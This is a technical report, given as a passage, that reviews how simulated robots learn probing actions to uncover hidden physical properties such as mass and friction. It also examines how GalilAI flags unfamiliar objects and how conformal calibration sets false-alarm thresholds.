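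The score does not always favor lifting over pushing. A push with twice the impulse makes every slide four times as long, which raises R to 12.7, more than the reward for lifting. An ordinary silhouette score would not change with scale, because it divides by the larger of the distances it compares. In practice, the robot's strength limits how far it can raise the reward by pushing harder.

#### The description-length argument

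The justification for the reward comes from information theory. If several properties affect an outcome and each contributes separate information, a record of the outcome needs a longer description than if only one property had affected it. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data, but no general procedure can compute it. Sontakke and colleagues instead use minimum description length, L(M) + L(O|M), the length of a model M plus the length of the data O given that model. They fix M as a model with two clusters, so only L(O|M) depends on the actions. Rewarding short descriptions therefore favours trajectories that fit two tight clusters.

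This argument assumes that the properties are independent. Suppose a manufacturer put rubber undersides on all its 0.5 kg blocks and on none of its 0.707 kg blocks, so that every block slid 6.4 cm after the standard push. Mass and friction would both affect the distance, yet the recordings would be as easy to describe as if the blocks were identical.

Rewarding short descriptions is not enough on its own either, because an agent that never touched the blocks would record the same trajectory every time, and identical trajectories have a short description. The reward avoids this by also counting the gap between clusters, which is zero when all the trajectories are identical.

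#### Searching for one property at a time

The agent uses the cross-entropy method to search for a good sequence of actions. It starts with 30 random sequences of six control signals each and tries every sequence in every training environment. It then shifts its sampling towards the top 10% and repeats, for 10 rounds in total. With 60 environments, finding one sequence takes 18,000 trials. At a minute per trial, this would take a physical robot twelve and a half days.

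Once the agent has an experiment that separates, say, heavy blocks from light ones, it searches for a new experiment within each group. It compares only blocks that it has already classed as similar in mass, because it cannot hold mass constant as a scientist would. Each further property splits every group in two, and each group needs its own experiment, so three properties take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments and ten take 1,023. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth. It affects training, but a new object needs only one trial per property, because each result determines which experiment comes next.

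The outcome is a short code such as "heavy, small, rolls". A block far heavier than any in training would still get the code for heavy, so the code alone does not show that an object is unfamiliar. GalilAI adds a check for unfamiliar objects.

### What the simulated robots learned

Sontakke and colleagues tested causal curiosity in CausalWorld, a simulator with a robot that has three fingers of three joints each. The smallest set-up had five environments, with blocks weighing 0.1 to 0.5 kg. Another had 30 environments and also varied the blocks' size, from 5 to 10 cm. The largest had 60 environments and included both cubes and spheres.

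To sort the blocks by mass, the robot learned to grasp and lift them, in some runs using the wall of its workspace for support. To separate cubes from spheres, it learned to push them gently sideways, which made the spheres roll. No one had specified any of these behaviours. In the same study, simulated walking bodies of varying mass learned to test their own mass. One did a front flip, and another, with four legs, reared up on its hind legs.

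When the researchers let the agent observe only the block's height, it learned to lift. Light blocks rose, fell and bounced, while heavy ones hardly moved. When it could observe only one horizontal coordinate, it learned to judge mass by pushing along that axis.

Friction never varied in these experiments, so a push was enough for that purpose, and the mass-friction confound remains untested. An experiment that varied both properties and let the agent observe all the coordinates would show whether the reward leads it to switch from pushing to lifting.

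The study's best-known figure, about 2.5 times less data, measures how fast the agents learned skills. Sontakke and colleagues compared the training needed to learn a behaviour through curiosity with the training needed to learn a similar one from an ordinary task reward. They then reused the curiosity-trained behaviours for two tasks, lifting a block to a set height and sending it in a set direction. None of this measures how accurately the robot identifies mass. Using both rewards at once gave worse results, because the causal curiosity reward is highest when some blocks rise and others stay put, while the lifting reward is highest when they all rise.

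In a further test, agents trained on blocks of 0.1 to 0.5 kg had to place blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg in a set position and orientation. Agents that received the codes did clearly better than those that did not.

### Choosing actions for the information they give

Causal curiosity sorts objects into groups. Other methods aim for numerical estimates and choose actions by how much they should reduce the uncertainty. Many of them use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on the unknown properties. If f is the predicted next state, θ is the list of unknown properties and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the Fisher information is

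I = (1/σ²) × the expected sum of (∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ over all time steps

This matrix limits how accurate an estimate can be, by a standard statistical result called the Cramér–Rao bound. If an estimate from one trajectory is right on average, its expected total squared error is at least the trace of I⁻¹, the sum of the diagonal entries of the inverse.

The two-block problem can also be shown algebraically. At the current values for an ordinary 0.5 kg block, the sliding distance falls by 51 cm per extra kilogram and by 32 cm per unit increase in the friction coefficient. The final distance is a single measurement, so the matrix has no inverse and the bound is infinite. Adding pushes of other strengths doesn't help, because a harder push multiplies both rates by the same factor. The block's weight depends only on its mass, so adding a weight reading makes the matrix invertible. With errors of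 1 cm in the sliding distance and 0.1 N in the weight, the robot could determine the mass to about 0.01 kg and the friction coefficient to about 0.035.

*ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) trains an exploration policy in simulation to make this bound as small as possible, averaging over a range of plausible values because the true properties are still unknown. The robot then carries out the policy for one real episode, and the researchers fit the simulator to the recording before training a policy for the actual task. In their example, hitting a ball to a target requires knowing the ball's mass, but almost any contact is enough to learn it. An exploration policy can therefore work on a real robot even when a task policy from the same inaccurate simulator fails.

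The simulator must include the hidden property. If it cannot represent liquid inside a container, the search will not reward shaking the container. Information can also be very uneven across the properties a simulator does include. *Learning What Matters* (2026) computed the Fisher information for the physical parameters of 26 robots and found that a few parameters can account for most of it.

#### Does choosing the push pay off?

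Dutta, Burdet and Kaboli (2023) used a related measure to choose pushes in *Push to know!*. Their system keeps a probability distribution over an object's position, mass, friction, centre of mass and rotational inertia. It predicts how far each candidate push would shift this distribution over the next several seconds, then carries out the push with the largest expected shift.

In simulation, the average error across the five properties was 14% of each property's range with chosen or random pushes and 15% with evenly spread ones. Errors varied less from case to case with chosen pushes than with random ones, and training the system took about 20% fewer chosen pushes than evenly spread ones. The mass error was 21% of a 1 kg range, or about 0.21 kg, which is the same as the difference between the two blocks in the running example.

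Song and Boularias compared three ways of choosing pushes: at random, as different as possible from earlier pushes, and where their candidate models disagreed most. Each candidate assumes different masses and frictions, so their disagreement can reveal hidden properties, unlike disagreement among models trained on the same blocks. Even so, they found no clear advantage over random pushes. But they measured the error in predicted position, and a model with the right product of mass and friction predicts sliding well even if both values are wrong. The comparison therefore had little chance of showing whether chosen pushes separate mass from friction.

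For chains of hinged links, chosen pushes led to significantly better mass estimates than random ones (Kumar, Ha and colleagues, 2019, *Estimating Mass Distribution of Articulated Objects using Non-prehensile Manipulation*). The study trained two neural networks in alternation. One predicts each link's share of the total mass, and the other chooses where and how fast to push, earning more reward as the prediction error falls. The method also avoids the friction confound, because the friction force on each link is proportional to its mass, so a different table surface leaves the shares unchanged. But converting the shares to actual masses requires already having the total mass.

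These results probably differ because informative pushes are rarer for chains than for single rigid objects. Almost any push moves a single rigid object and reveals something about it, but a badly placed push on a chain may barely move it, or may fold it up so that quite different pushes leave it in the same position.

### Policies that probe before they act

Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, train a separate policy just for probing. It acts for 10 time steps, and an encoder turns the resulting trajectory into an embedding. The reward depends on two forward models, only one of which receives the embedding:

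reward = prediction error without the embedding − prediction error with it

A probe earns reward if it makes later transitions easier to predict. The task policy then takes the embedding as an extra input.

In Striker, one of the simulated tasks, a robot arm hits an object towards a target. The object's mass and damping vary between episodes. With the probing policy, the object stopped an average of 16.2 cm from the target in environments new to the agent. A policy given the true mass and damping averaged 13.3 cm, and one given no such information averaged 29.7 cm. Replacing the learned probe with ten random actions gave an average of 41.0 cm, worse than using no probe, perhaps because random arm movements seldom touch the object.

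The advantage in Striker depended on two things that are easy to do in simulation. During training, Zhou and colleagues could put different environments into the same state and apply the same action, so any difference in outcome came from the hidden properties. Without data from these comparisons, the average distance was 29.3 cm. They could also reset the scene after the probe. When the task started from the state the probe had left, the result was about the same as for the policy that had no information. In their other task, with a hopping robot, the probe still helped without a reset.

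### What the methods require

| Work | Needed for training | Needed for a new object |
|---|---|---|
| Sontakke and colleagues | Thousands of trials with resets; each object's position and orientation | One trial per property, with a reset before each |
| Memmel and colleagues | A simulator that includes the unknown properties | One recorded episode |
| Dutta and colleagues | True positions and property values for the training objects | Several pushes; a depth camera and a touch sensor |
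| Song and Boularias | No training, but a physics model | Five pushes; known forces and tracked positions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Simulated chains with known masses | A few pushes; the chain's position at rest |
| Zhou and colleagues | Varied environments that researchers can set to the same state | Ten time steps, preferably followed by a reset |

Resets are the hardest of these requirements to meet outside a laboratory. A robot can push a block back to its starting place, but it cannot undo a spill or a break.

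Training also limits which properties the robot learns to probe. If every training block has a friction coefficient of 0.4, neither causal curiosity nor the reward of Zhou and colleagues favours an action that tests friction, because the blocks don't differ in friction. Engineers who use the method of Memmel and colleagues can add friction to the list of unknowns, but only if they think of it. Otherwise the robot will notice a rubber underside only if friction happens to affect a probe it learned for another purpose. A push along the table would reveal the rubber, but a clean lift would not because it isolates mass.

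## How does GalilAI decide that an object is outside its training, and how well does it work?

GalilAI adds a check for unfamiliar objects to causal curiosity. The robot picks out the training objects that the new one seems to resemble, then searches for an action that makes the new object respond differently from all of them. If it finds one, it flags the object as unfamiliar. Sontakke and colleagues presented the method at the 2022 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics. They named it after Galileo Galilei, whose experiments with falling bodies one of their simulated agents happened to imitate.

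### In-task and out-of-task changes

Let H be the set of all hidden properties and H′ the subset that varied during training. The remaining properties, H − H′, stayed constant. Sontakke and colleagues define two kinds of test case:

- A case is in-task if every property in H − H′ still has its training value.
- A case is out-of-task if at least one property in H − H′ has a different value.

In the GalilAI paper's example, the training cubes vary in mass and size, so a new combination of the two is in-task. A broken actuator is out-of-task because every training lift used a working one.

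The size of a change doesn't determine whether a block is out-of-task. The 2 kg block from the earlier example is in-task, but even a tiny change in a property that was constant in training makes a block out-of-task. If every training block had a friction coefficient of 0.4, a block with a coefficient of 0.401 is out-of-task, although the standard push would slide it only 0.3 mm less far. The definitions also don't depend on whether the policy still works, so a robot may handle an out-of-task block without trouble and drop an in-task one.

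### The algorithm

GalilAI has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the test case, and its encoder turns the resulting trajectory into an embedding.
2. The agent collects every training case whose embedding lies within a distance ε of the new one. Sontakke and colleagues call this collection the belief set and leave the choice of ε to the designer.
3. The agent searches for a sequence of actions that splits the belief set and the test case into two well-separated clusters. It tries each candidate sequence on all of them and scores the result with the causal curiosity reward.
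4. If the test case ends up in a cluster of its own, the agent raises an alarm. Otherwise it treats the case as in-task.

The rubber-bottomed block from the earlier example illustrates the steps together. It has a mass of 0.5 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.8, while the training blocks ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 kg and all had a coefficient of 0.4. The standard push slides the new block 6.4 cm, about as far as a 0.7 kg training block. Suppose the encoder therefore places it near three training blocks of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 kg, which become the belief set. These slide 6.9, 6.5 and 6.1 cm, so the push does not distinguish the new block from them.

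The robot then tries a lift with a force of 6 N. The new block rises 9.9 cm in 0.3 seconds, while the three training blocks, which all weigh more than 6 N, stay on the table. The new block forms its own cluster, so the robot raises an alarm. The result shows that the block is not merely a heavy one, but it does not identify rubber as the cause.

Sontakke and colleagues expect this to work because the members of a belief set have similar values of the varied properties and identical values of the constant ones, so the search has little basis for dividing them. When a test case differs in a constant property, the search can make a much better division, with all the known cases on one side and the test case on the other.

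The first step requires an agent that already represents the differences between its training cases. Sontakke and colleagues consider this a fairly general assumption, since an agent that performs well across varied environments must represent those differences explicitly or implicitly. However, the second step measures distances in an explicit embedding, so a policy that represents weight only implicitly would need an extra encoder.

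### The objective, worked on lift heights

The reward in step 3 is R from causal curiosity, the gap between the two clusters minus the spread within each, which is zero for a cluster with one member. In a hypothetical case, the height of each block after a fixed lift stands in for its whole trajectory. Three known blocks rise 0, 0.5 and 1 cm, and the test block rises 9 cm. Putting the test block in its own cluster gives a gap of 8 cm and a spread of 1 cm among the known blocks, so R = 8 − 1 − 0 = 7. Every other division gives a much lower R, so the robot correctly raises an alarm.

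Now suppose that the test block rises only 1.6 cm and that no other action separates the blocks better than this lift. The three best divisions are:

| Cluster 1 (cm) | Cluster 2 (cm) | Gap | Sum of spreads | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | **1.6** | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 0, 0.5 | 1, **1.6** | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5, 1, **1.6** | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

The best value is negative because the gap is smaller than the spread, but the test block is still by itself, so the rule in step 4 would raise an alarm. With the 6 N lift from the earlier example, a block that rises 1.6 cm is only about 8 g lighter than one that rises 1 cm. If mass varied in training, this difference is ordinary for the task and the alarm is false. With these three known blocks, the rule would flag any test block that rose more than 1.5 cm.

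The rule as printed therefore needs a minimum separation. Sontakke and colleagues describe in-task cases as having poorly separated clusters and a low reward, but their formula for the alarm checks only whether the test case is alone in its cluster. The alarm could use a minimum distance between clusters, like the one already in their definition of a causal factor. A minimum gap of 3 cm, for example, would keep the alarm for the block that rose 9 cm and cancel it for the one that rose 1.6 cm. Requiring a positive reward would be a weaker safeguard, since a block that rose 2.1 cm would still trigger the alarm with R = 0.1. The rule already limits alarms somewhat, because only one of several similar blocks can be the odd one out.

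Without a minimum, a precise simulator makes the problem worse. *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity* (2025) independently tested the search that GalilAI uses. The robot correctly separated all masses of 0.4993 to 0.4996 kg from those of 0.4998 to 0.5 kg, a gap of 0.2 g. The search had more help than GalilAI gets, because its reward included the true groups. Still, the result suggests that a simulated robot can find an action that separates almost any two non-identical objects.

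### The size of the belief set

The distance ε can cause errors in both directions. If it is so small that the belief set has only one member, splitting that member and the test case into two clusters leaves the test case alone, however it behaves. If no training case lies within ε, there is nothing to compare. An extremely unusual object is the most likely to have an empty belief set, so it would make sense to treat an empty set as an alarm.

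A belief set that is too broad can hide an unfamiliar object. Suppose it includes both heavy and light blocks, which rise 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm, and the test block rises 14 cm. Dividing the blocks between 1 and 9 cm gives R = 8 − 1 − 5 = 2, while separating the test block from the rest gives R = 4 − 10 − 0 = −6. The search therefore divides the blocks by weight, and the robot raises no alarm. If the belief set held only the blocks that rose 9 and 10 cm, the search would separate the test block, with R = 3.

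In the published experiments, Sontakke and colleagues used causal curiosity to represent the training cases, and its codes have only two values per property. If only mass varied, a belief set built from these codes would contain either the training blocks in one half of the mass range or all of them. An encoder with a continuous scale for mass would allow a narrower selection of blocks.

The algorithm can also flag an object that the definitions count as in-task. A 2 kg block is in-task for a robot that trained on blocks of 0.4 to 0.8 kg, because mass varied in training. The robot's belief set would consist of the heaviest training blocks. A 12 N lift would raise blocks of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 kg by between 23 and 33 cm in 0.3 seconds but leave the 2 kg block on the table, separating it from the others with an R of about 14. Most operators would want that alarm, but a test that follows the definitions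 would count it as false. The published experiments have no separate condition for extreme values of a property that varied in training.

### Six simulated tests

Sontakke and colleagues trained agents on several values of one property while holding a second property constant, then tested them on a range of values of the second property. For each combination of values, they ran the method with 10 random seeds (different starting points for the random choices in the search) and counted how many runs raised an alarm. A perfect method would raise 0 alarms for every combination with the training value of the second property and 10 for every other combination.

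Three tests used CausalWorld, the simulator with the three-fingered robot, with one object in each environment. One test changed the block's mass from its training value of 0.5 kg. The other two imitated faults in the robot by changing its perception frequency, which is how often it reads its sensors, and the damping of its motors, which is how strongly they resist motion.

The other three tests used the physics simulator MuJoCo and three simulated bodies that learn to move: a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a walker. These tests changed the wind, gravity and the body's mass.

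| Simulator | Changed at test | Varied in training | Outcome for GalilAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | Perception frequency | Block mass | Detected every change; no false alarms |
| CausalWorld | Motor damping | Block mass or size | Detected larger changes; no false alarms |
| CausalWorld | Block mass | Block size | Detected larger changes; no false alarms |
| MuJoCo | Wind | Body mass | Relatively easy; best with the half-cheetah |
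| MuJoCo | Body mass | Ground friction | Detected large changes; often missed 0.8 and 1.2 times normal mass |
| MuJoCo | Gravity | Body mass | Weak near the normal 9.8 m/s²; better further away |

The misses close to the training values are partly expected, since a small change has a small effect. But a 20% change in mass can have a large effect. In the running example, a 20% increase shortens the slide of a 0.5 kg block from 12.7 to 8.8 cm, which is 3.9 standard deviations for a forward model with a standard deviation of 1 cm. GalilAI's poor results at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal mass came from the half-cheetah and the hopper, whose motion is far more complicated than a slide. The method can therefore miss a 20% change in mass even though the search is free to choose the action.

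The evidence that GalilAI detects unfamiliar objects comes from only one of its six tests, in which the mass of a simulated block changed after training on blocks of different sizes. This test does match the case of two blocks that look alike, and the method succeeded once the mass was far enough from 0.5 kg. No test changed a block's friction. Of the other five tests, two concern faults in the robot, and the three in MuJoCo concern the agent's own body or its surroundings.

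### What the agents learned to do

Sontakke and colleagues also found that when gravity changed and body mass had varied in training, the search led the agent to let itself fall freely. Gravity pulls a heavier body harder, but the body also takes more force to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. All the known bodies therefore fall at the same rate, and only a change in gravity makes the test body fall differently. In 0.3 seconds, a body falls 44 cm under normal gravity and 53 cm if gravity is 20% stronger.

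That makes the weak detection near 9.8 m/s² puzzling, because the known bodies should move almost identically in free fall. One possible reason is that a body that has to jump before falling takes off at a speed that depends on its mass. The known bodies' motion would then vary again, which could hide a small change in gravity.

To detect wind, agents used their bodies as sails, or did front flips and rolls in the direction of the wind to see how far it carried them. When ground friction had varied and body mass changed, they did headstands and handstands, which avoid horizontal motion, so friction had little effect on the result. Lifting a block instead of pushing it limits the effect of friction in the same way.

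In CausalWorld, the training blocks differed in size, and the test changed their mass. One finger pushed the block to another finger, which pushed it on. Only a light block made it all the way, because the robot's push was too weak to move heavy ones. Friction was constant in this experiment, so its effect could not be mistaken for that of mass. Otherwise, a block with a rubber underside could also fail to make it all the way and raise the same alarm.

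GalilAI tested for a change in perception frequency with a push that moved the block only when the frame rate was wrong. Sontakke and colleagues call this result interesting but don't explain it. A possible explanation is that a slower control loop holds each command for longer, so the same sequence of commands moves the finger further and it reaches a block it would normally miss.

These descriptions come from selected recordings, and Sontakke and colleagues do not count how often each behaviour appeared. The recordings still support the claim that the search can find sensible probes without anyone specifying them.

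### The comparison with the baseline

Sontakke and colleagues compared GalilAI with the baseline described earlier, which they built to score the divergence between networks trained on a known environment and on the test environment. They report that GalilAI significantly outperformed the baseline, which had low detection accuracy and a high false-alarm rate.

The baseline's threshold could explain much of this. The networks were trained with several random seeds, and the threshold was the mean divergence from the first few. Two sets of networks never agree exactly, even if they learn from the same environment, so familiar cases also produce a range of scores. With the threshold at their mean, about half the familiar cases would raise an alarm if the scores were symmetrical around it, and 37% would if they followed an exponential distribution. A threshold at the 95th percentile would have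 reduced the false-alarm rate to about 5%.

The printed formula computes the mean from models of the test environment itself, the same quantity that it later compares with the threshold. Scores from further seeds would then fall above and below the mean in similar proportions whether or not the environment had changed. The detector would therefore do little better than chance, however well its scores separated familiar from changed environments.

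Comparing the two methods by AUROC would avoid the problem of the baseline's poor threshold, because AUROC doesn't require choosing one. The baseline already produces a score, and GalilAI could use the gap between clusters as its score. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of GalilAI's lead comes from choosing its actions and how much from the baseline's threshold.

### How much can ten runs show?

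GalilAI raised no false alarms in CausalWorld, which is encouraging, particularly since the rule as printed should sometimes isolate an ordinary block. But 10 runs per combination are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Zero false alarms in 10 independent runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26% per run, since at that rate all 10 runs would still pass without an alarm about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, 10 detections in 10 runs are compatible with a detection rate as low as 74%.

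Combining the results for several familiar combinations narrows the range. If there were five, with no alarms in 50 independent runs, the upper limit would fall to about 6%. But this assumes that every run has the same false-alarm rate, which may not be true. A new seed changes the random choices in the search but not the simulated block, so results from ten seeds are weak evidence of how the method would perform on ten different familiar blocks.

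Results between the extremes are even less certain. For example, 7 alarms in 10 runs would be compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The experiments can therefore show that detection improves with the size of the change, but not exactly where it becomes reliable.

### An independent test of the search

GalilAI has attracted little follow-up work. The January 2026 version of the publication list from Sontakke and colleagues' laboratory shows three citations of the preprint. The closest work to a replication is *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*, which tested the search for informative actions without the alarm for unfamiliar objects.

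That study used the published causal curiosity code in CausalWorld. Each experiment had ten environments with low values of a property and ten with high values, and the robot had to find actions that separated the two groups. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that the robot identifies with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. A perfect classification scores 1, and guessing between two equal groups scores about 0.5.

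When only one property varied, the F1 score was 1 for mass, size, gravity, sliding friction and spinning friction (resistance to turning on the spot). It mostly stayed at 1 when the gap between the groups shrank to about 4% of their width, and the lowest score was 0.90, for mass. But the clusters became less distinct, and their separation score fell by about a quarter.

In the harder test, a second property varied at random within both groups. This is closer to GalilAI's situation, because the members of a belief set still differ somewhat in the properties that varied in training. The study used two searches: the cross-entropy method, which was the original one, and a search in which a neural network learned to choose the actions.

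| Property to identify | Other property that varied | F1, original search | F1, neural-network search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Any one of the others | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mass | Sliding friction | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mass | Size | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Sliding friction | Mass | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sliding friction | Size | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Gravity | Size | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Spinning friction | Size | 0.55 | 0.55 |

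The results for mass and sliding friction address the confound that the original causal curiosity experiments left out. The robot identified mass almost perfectly when friction also varied, but it made more mistakes identifying friction when mass also varied. A plausible reason is that lifting an object isolates its mass, while isolating friction requires something less obvious, such as tracking how quickly a freely sliding block slows down.

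This suggests that GalilAI would detect a heavier block among blocks of varied friction more easily than a rubber-bottomed block among blocks of varied mass. The comparison is loose because the study separated groups of ten, while GalilAI has to single out one case. The study's search also had the advantage of a reward that included the F1 score, which is calculated from the true groups. GalilAI has no such labels, although its belief set should reduce how much the other property varies.

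The study did not test mass and gravity together, on the grounds that their effects partly counteract each other. This combination was the hardest for GalilAI. In another set of experiments, gravity influenced the values of the two kinds of friction, which violates the causal curiosity reward's assumption that properties are independent. The F1 scores were still 1 in nearly every case, and the lowest was 0.95. Dependence between properties may therefore be less harmful than the theory implies, at least when labels guide the search.

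### Training objects at hand

GalilAI has to search again for every test case, whereas causal curiosity does all its searching during training. GalilAI must also try each sequence on the belief set as well as on the new object. With the search settings from the original causal curiosity experiments (30 sequences in each of 10 rounds), three known blocks and one new block would need 1,200 trials. At a minute each, these would take 20 hours, and the robot would handle the new block 300 times. If the object were fragile or dangerous, that much handling could cause the harm the alarm is meant to prevent.

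A simulator can reload a training environment at any time, but a physical robot needs the actual training blocks within reach. Recordings of those blocks can't replace them, because the search keeps trying new action sequences. Simulated copies would remove the need to keep the blocks, but the new block would then be the only real one, so any mismatch between the simulator and the real world could put it in a cluster of its own.

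The robot could test a new object in only a handful of trials if its designers found a few good probes in advance and recorded how the training objects respond to them. It would then compare the new object's responses with the recordings. However, it could no longer invent a probe for a change that its designers had not foreseen, and that ability is the main attraction of GalilAI.

Searching on physical objects also makes it more likely that an accident will be taken as evidence that an object is unfamiliar. Suppose that in 1% of lifts the grip slips on the new block but on none of the known ones. Over 300 sequences, this has a 95% chance of happening at least once. The search keeps the sequence that separates the objects best, so it may well keep one in which the grip slipped. Repeating that sequence on every object before raising an alarm would catch most such cases.

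Faults in the robot also work differently outside a simulator. Sontakke and colleagues could damp the motors only in the test environment, but on a physical robot, a worn motor also weakens the pushes on the training blocks. In the earlier example, the worn motor makes an ordinary 0.5 kg block slide 6.4 cm, so the encoder estimates its mass at about 0.7 kg. But the training blocks of that mass now slide only about 3 cm, so the ordinary block differs from them and triggers an alarm. Only a 0.5 kg training block would slide equally far and show that the block is ordinary, but the belief set would not include one.

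## Where should the alarm threshold be set, and how many false alarms follow?

The baseline in the GalilAI experiments used a mean score as its threshold, which may have caused many false alarms. Other detectors compare each new score with scores from a calibration set, a group of known cases that engineers keep out of training. They set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores or at the largest one, or they use a conformal p-value, which depends on how the new score ranks among them.

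Suppose engineers push 19 familiar 0.5 kg blocks once each and record how far each slide departs from the predicted 12.7 cm. In order of size, the 19 scores in centimetres are:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0

| Rule | Threshold (cm) | Expected false-alarm rate per block |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.77 | About 42%, if the errors follow a bell curve |
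| 90th percentile | 1.6 | 10% |
| Largest score | 2.0 | 5% |
| Conformal p-value of 0.05 or less | 2.0 | 5% |

A threshold set at a percentile of the familiar blocks' scores is easy to interpret, but it gives more false alarms than intended when there are few scores. With only 10 scores, the 90th percentile is the ninth smallest, and another familiar block has a 2 in 11 chance of scoring higher, so the false-alarm rate is 18% instead of 10%. With 1,000 scores, the difference is negligible.

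Setting the threshold at the largest calibration score gives a false-alarm rate of 5% with 19 scores and 0.1% with 999. But a single botched push during calibration can raise this threshold enough that the detector misses unfamiliar blocks. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues use the largest held-out score for PEDM, the detector based on the smallest sampled error, and a high percentile for most of the others.

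The conformal p-value of a new object is

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration scores. The 0.707 kg block, with a score of 6.3 cm, exceeds all 19, so its p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. A new block with a score of 1.3 cm has four calibration scores at least as large, so its p-value is 5/20 = 0.25. The system raises an alarm if p is no larger than a chosen level α.

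### Why the conformal guarantee holds

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that putting the cases in a different order would not change the probability of the data. If the new block is familiar and exchangeable with the 19 calibration blocks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It is the largest with probability 1/20 and among the two largest with probability 2/20. In general, if no two scores are equal,

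P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) ≤ α

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Ties can only make alarms rarer. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the same quantity as a lower limit on the false-alarm rate and α as the upper limit, so the rule is hardly more cautious than it needs to be.

This argument does not depend on friction, mass or the quality of the forward model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) emphasise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds for any distribution of the data and even for a very poor model. But the guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every block a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it would detect only 5% of unfamiliar blocks.

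With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm at the 1% level requires at least 99 cases and one at the 0.1% level at least 999.

### What weakens the guarantee

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but a given robot has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the actual rate varies between sets according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With n = 19 blocks and α = 5%, about one calibration set in seven gives a false-alarm rate above 10%. With 99 blocks, only one in 40 does.

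Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets. In their example with 1,000 calibration cases and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. The correction makes alarms rarer, so the detector misses more unfamiliar objects.

The guarantee fails if familiar objects respond differently after calibration. For example, a worn motor that delivers 2% less impulse shortens every slide by about 0.5 cm. If slides have a standard deviation of 1 cm and the threshold is at the true 5% level, the false-alarm rate rises to about 8%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds this increase by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Here that distance is 20%, so the limit is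 25%, far above the actual 8%. The distance is also hard to estimate without knowing both distributions.

Engineers can reduce the problem by giving recent calibration cases more weight. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the remaining error is small if conditions drift slowly, or if many cases have been collected since the last sudden change.

### Counting objects instead of pushes

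Pushes of the same object tend to produce similar scores. A mug with a slightly rough base slides short every time, so 100 scores from it are closer to one piece of evidence than to 100. If a robot pushes each of 30 familiar objects 100 times, treating the 3,000 scores as exchangeable would wrongly suggest that the data can support a false-alarm rate of 1 in 3,001.

In the extreme case, every push of an object gives the same score, so the 3,000 scores contain only 30 different values. A new familiar object then has a 1/31 chance, or about 3%, of being the most extreme of the 31 objects. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the new object is the most extreme cannot guarantee a lower false-alarm rate per object, however many more pushes the robot makes. Engineers could guarantee a rate below 3% by assuming, say, that objects vary according to a bell curve, but the guarantee would then depend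 on how accurate that assumption is.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adapts conformal calibration to such groups. In its example of children in classrooms, the classrooms must be exchangeable with each other, and the children must be exchangeable within each classroom. With K calibration objects, each object gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its pushes. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new object. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. With 30 objects and α = 2%, the finite scores carry only 96.8% of the weight, short of the required 98%, so the threshold is infinite and the system never raises an alarm.

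This method is cautious when there are few groups, as *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) points out. With 30 objects and α = 5%, the threshold lies at the 98.2nd percentile of the weighted scores instead of the 95th. The paper also extends the method to use a few early measurements from the new group, which helps with prediction but could hide an unfamiliar object. If the heavier block's first pushes pulled the prediction towards 6.4 cm, its later slides would look more normal.

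The guarantee from Lee and colleagues covers a single push of a new object. If the robot pushes each object ten times and raises an alarm when any push scores too high, engineers should take the highest score from ten pushes of each of the 30 calibration objects and apply the ordinary conformal rule to those 30 scores.

The same reasoning applies to simulated episodes. Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on 30 familiar trajectories of up to 500 steps each. These contain up to 15,000 steps but are only 30 episodes, so without further assumptions, a threshold set from them cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/31 per episode.

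### When the new object is the odd one out

Ranking also yields a false-alarm rate for GalilAI's rule, which raises an alarm when the test case ends up in a cluster of its own. The derivation is this report's own, not a result from the GalilAI paper. Take n known cases and one familiar test case, all exchangeable, and suppose that the search treats all n + 1 of them alike. If n is at least 2, there are at least three cases, so the two clusters cannot both have a single member. At most one case is therefore alone, and each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be that one. This gives

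false-alarm rate = P(some case is alone)/(n + 1) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

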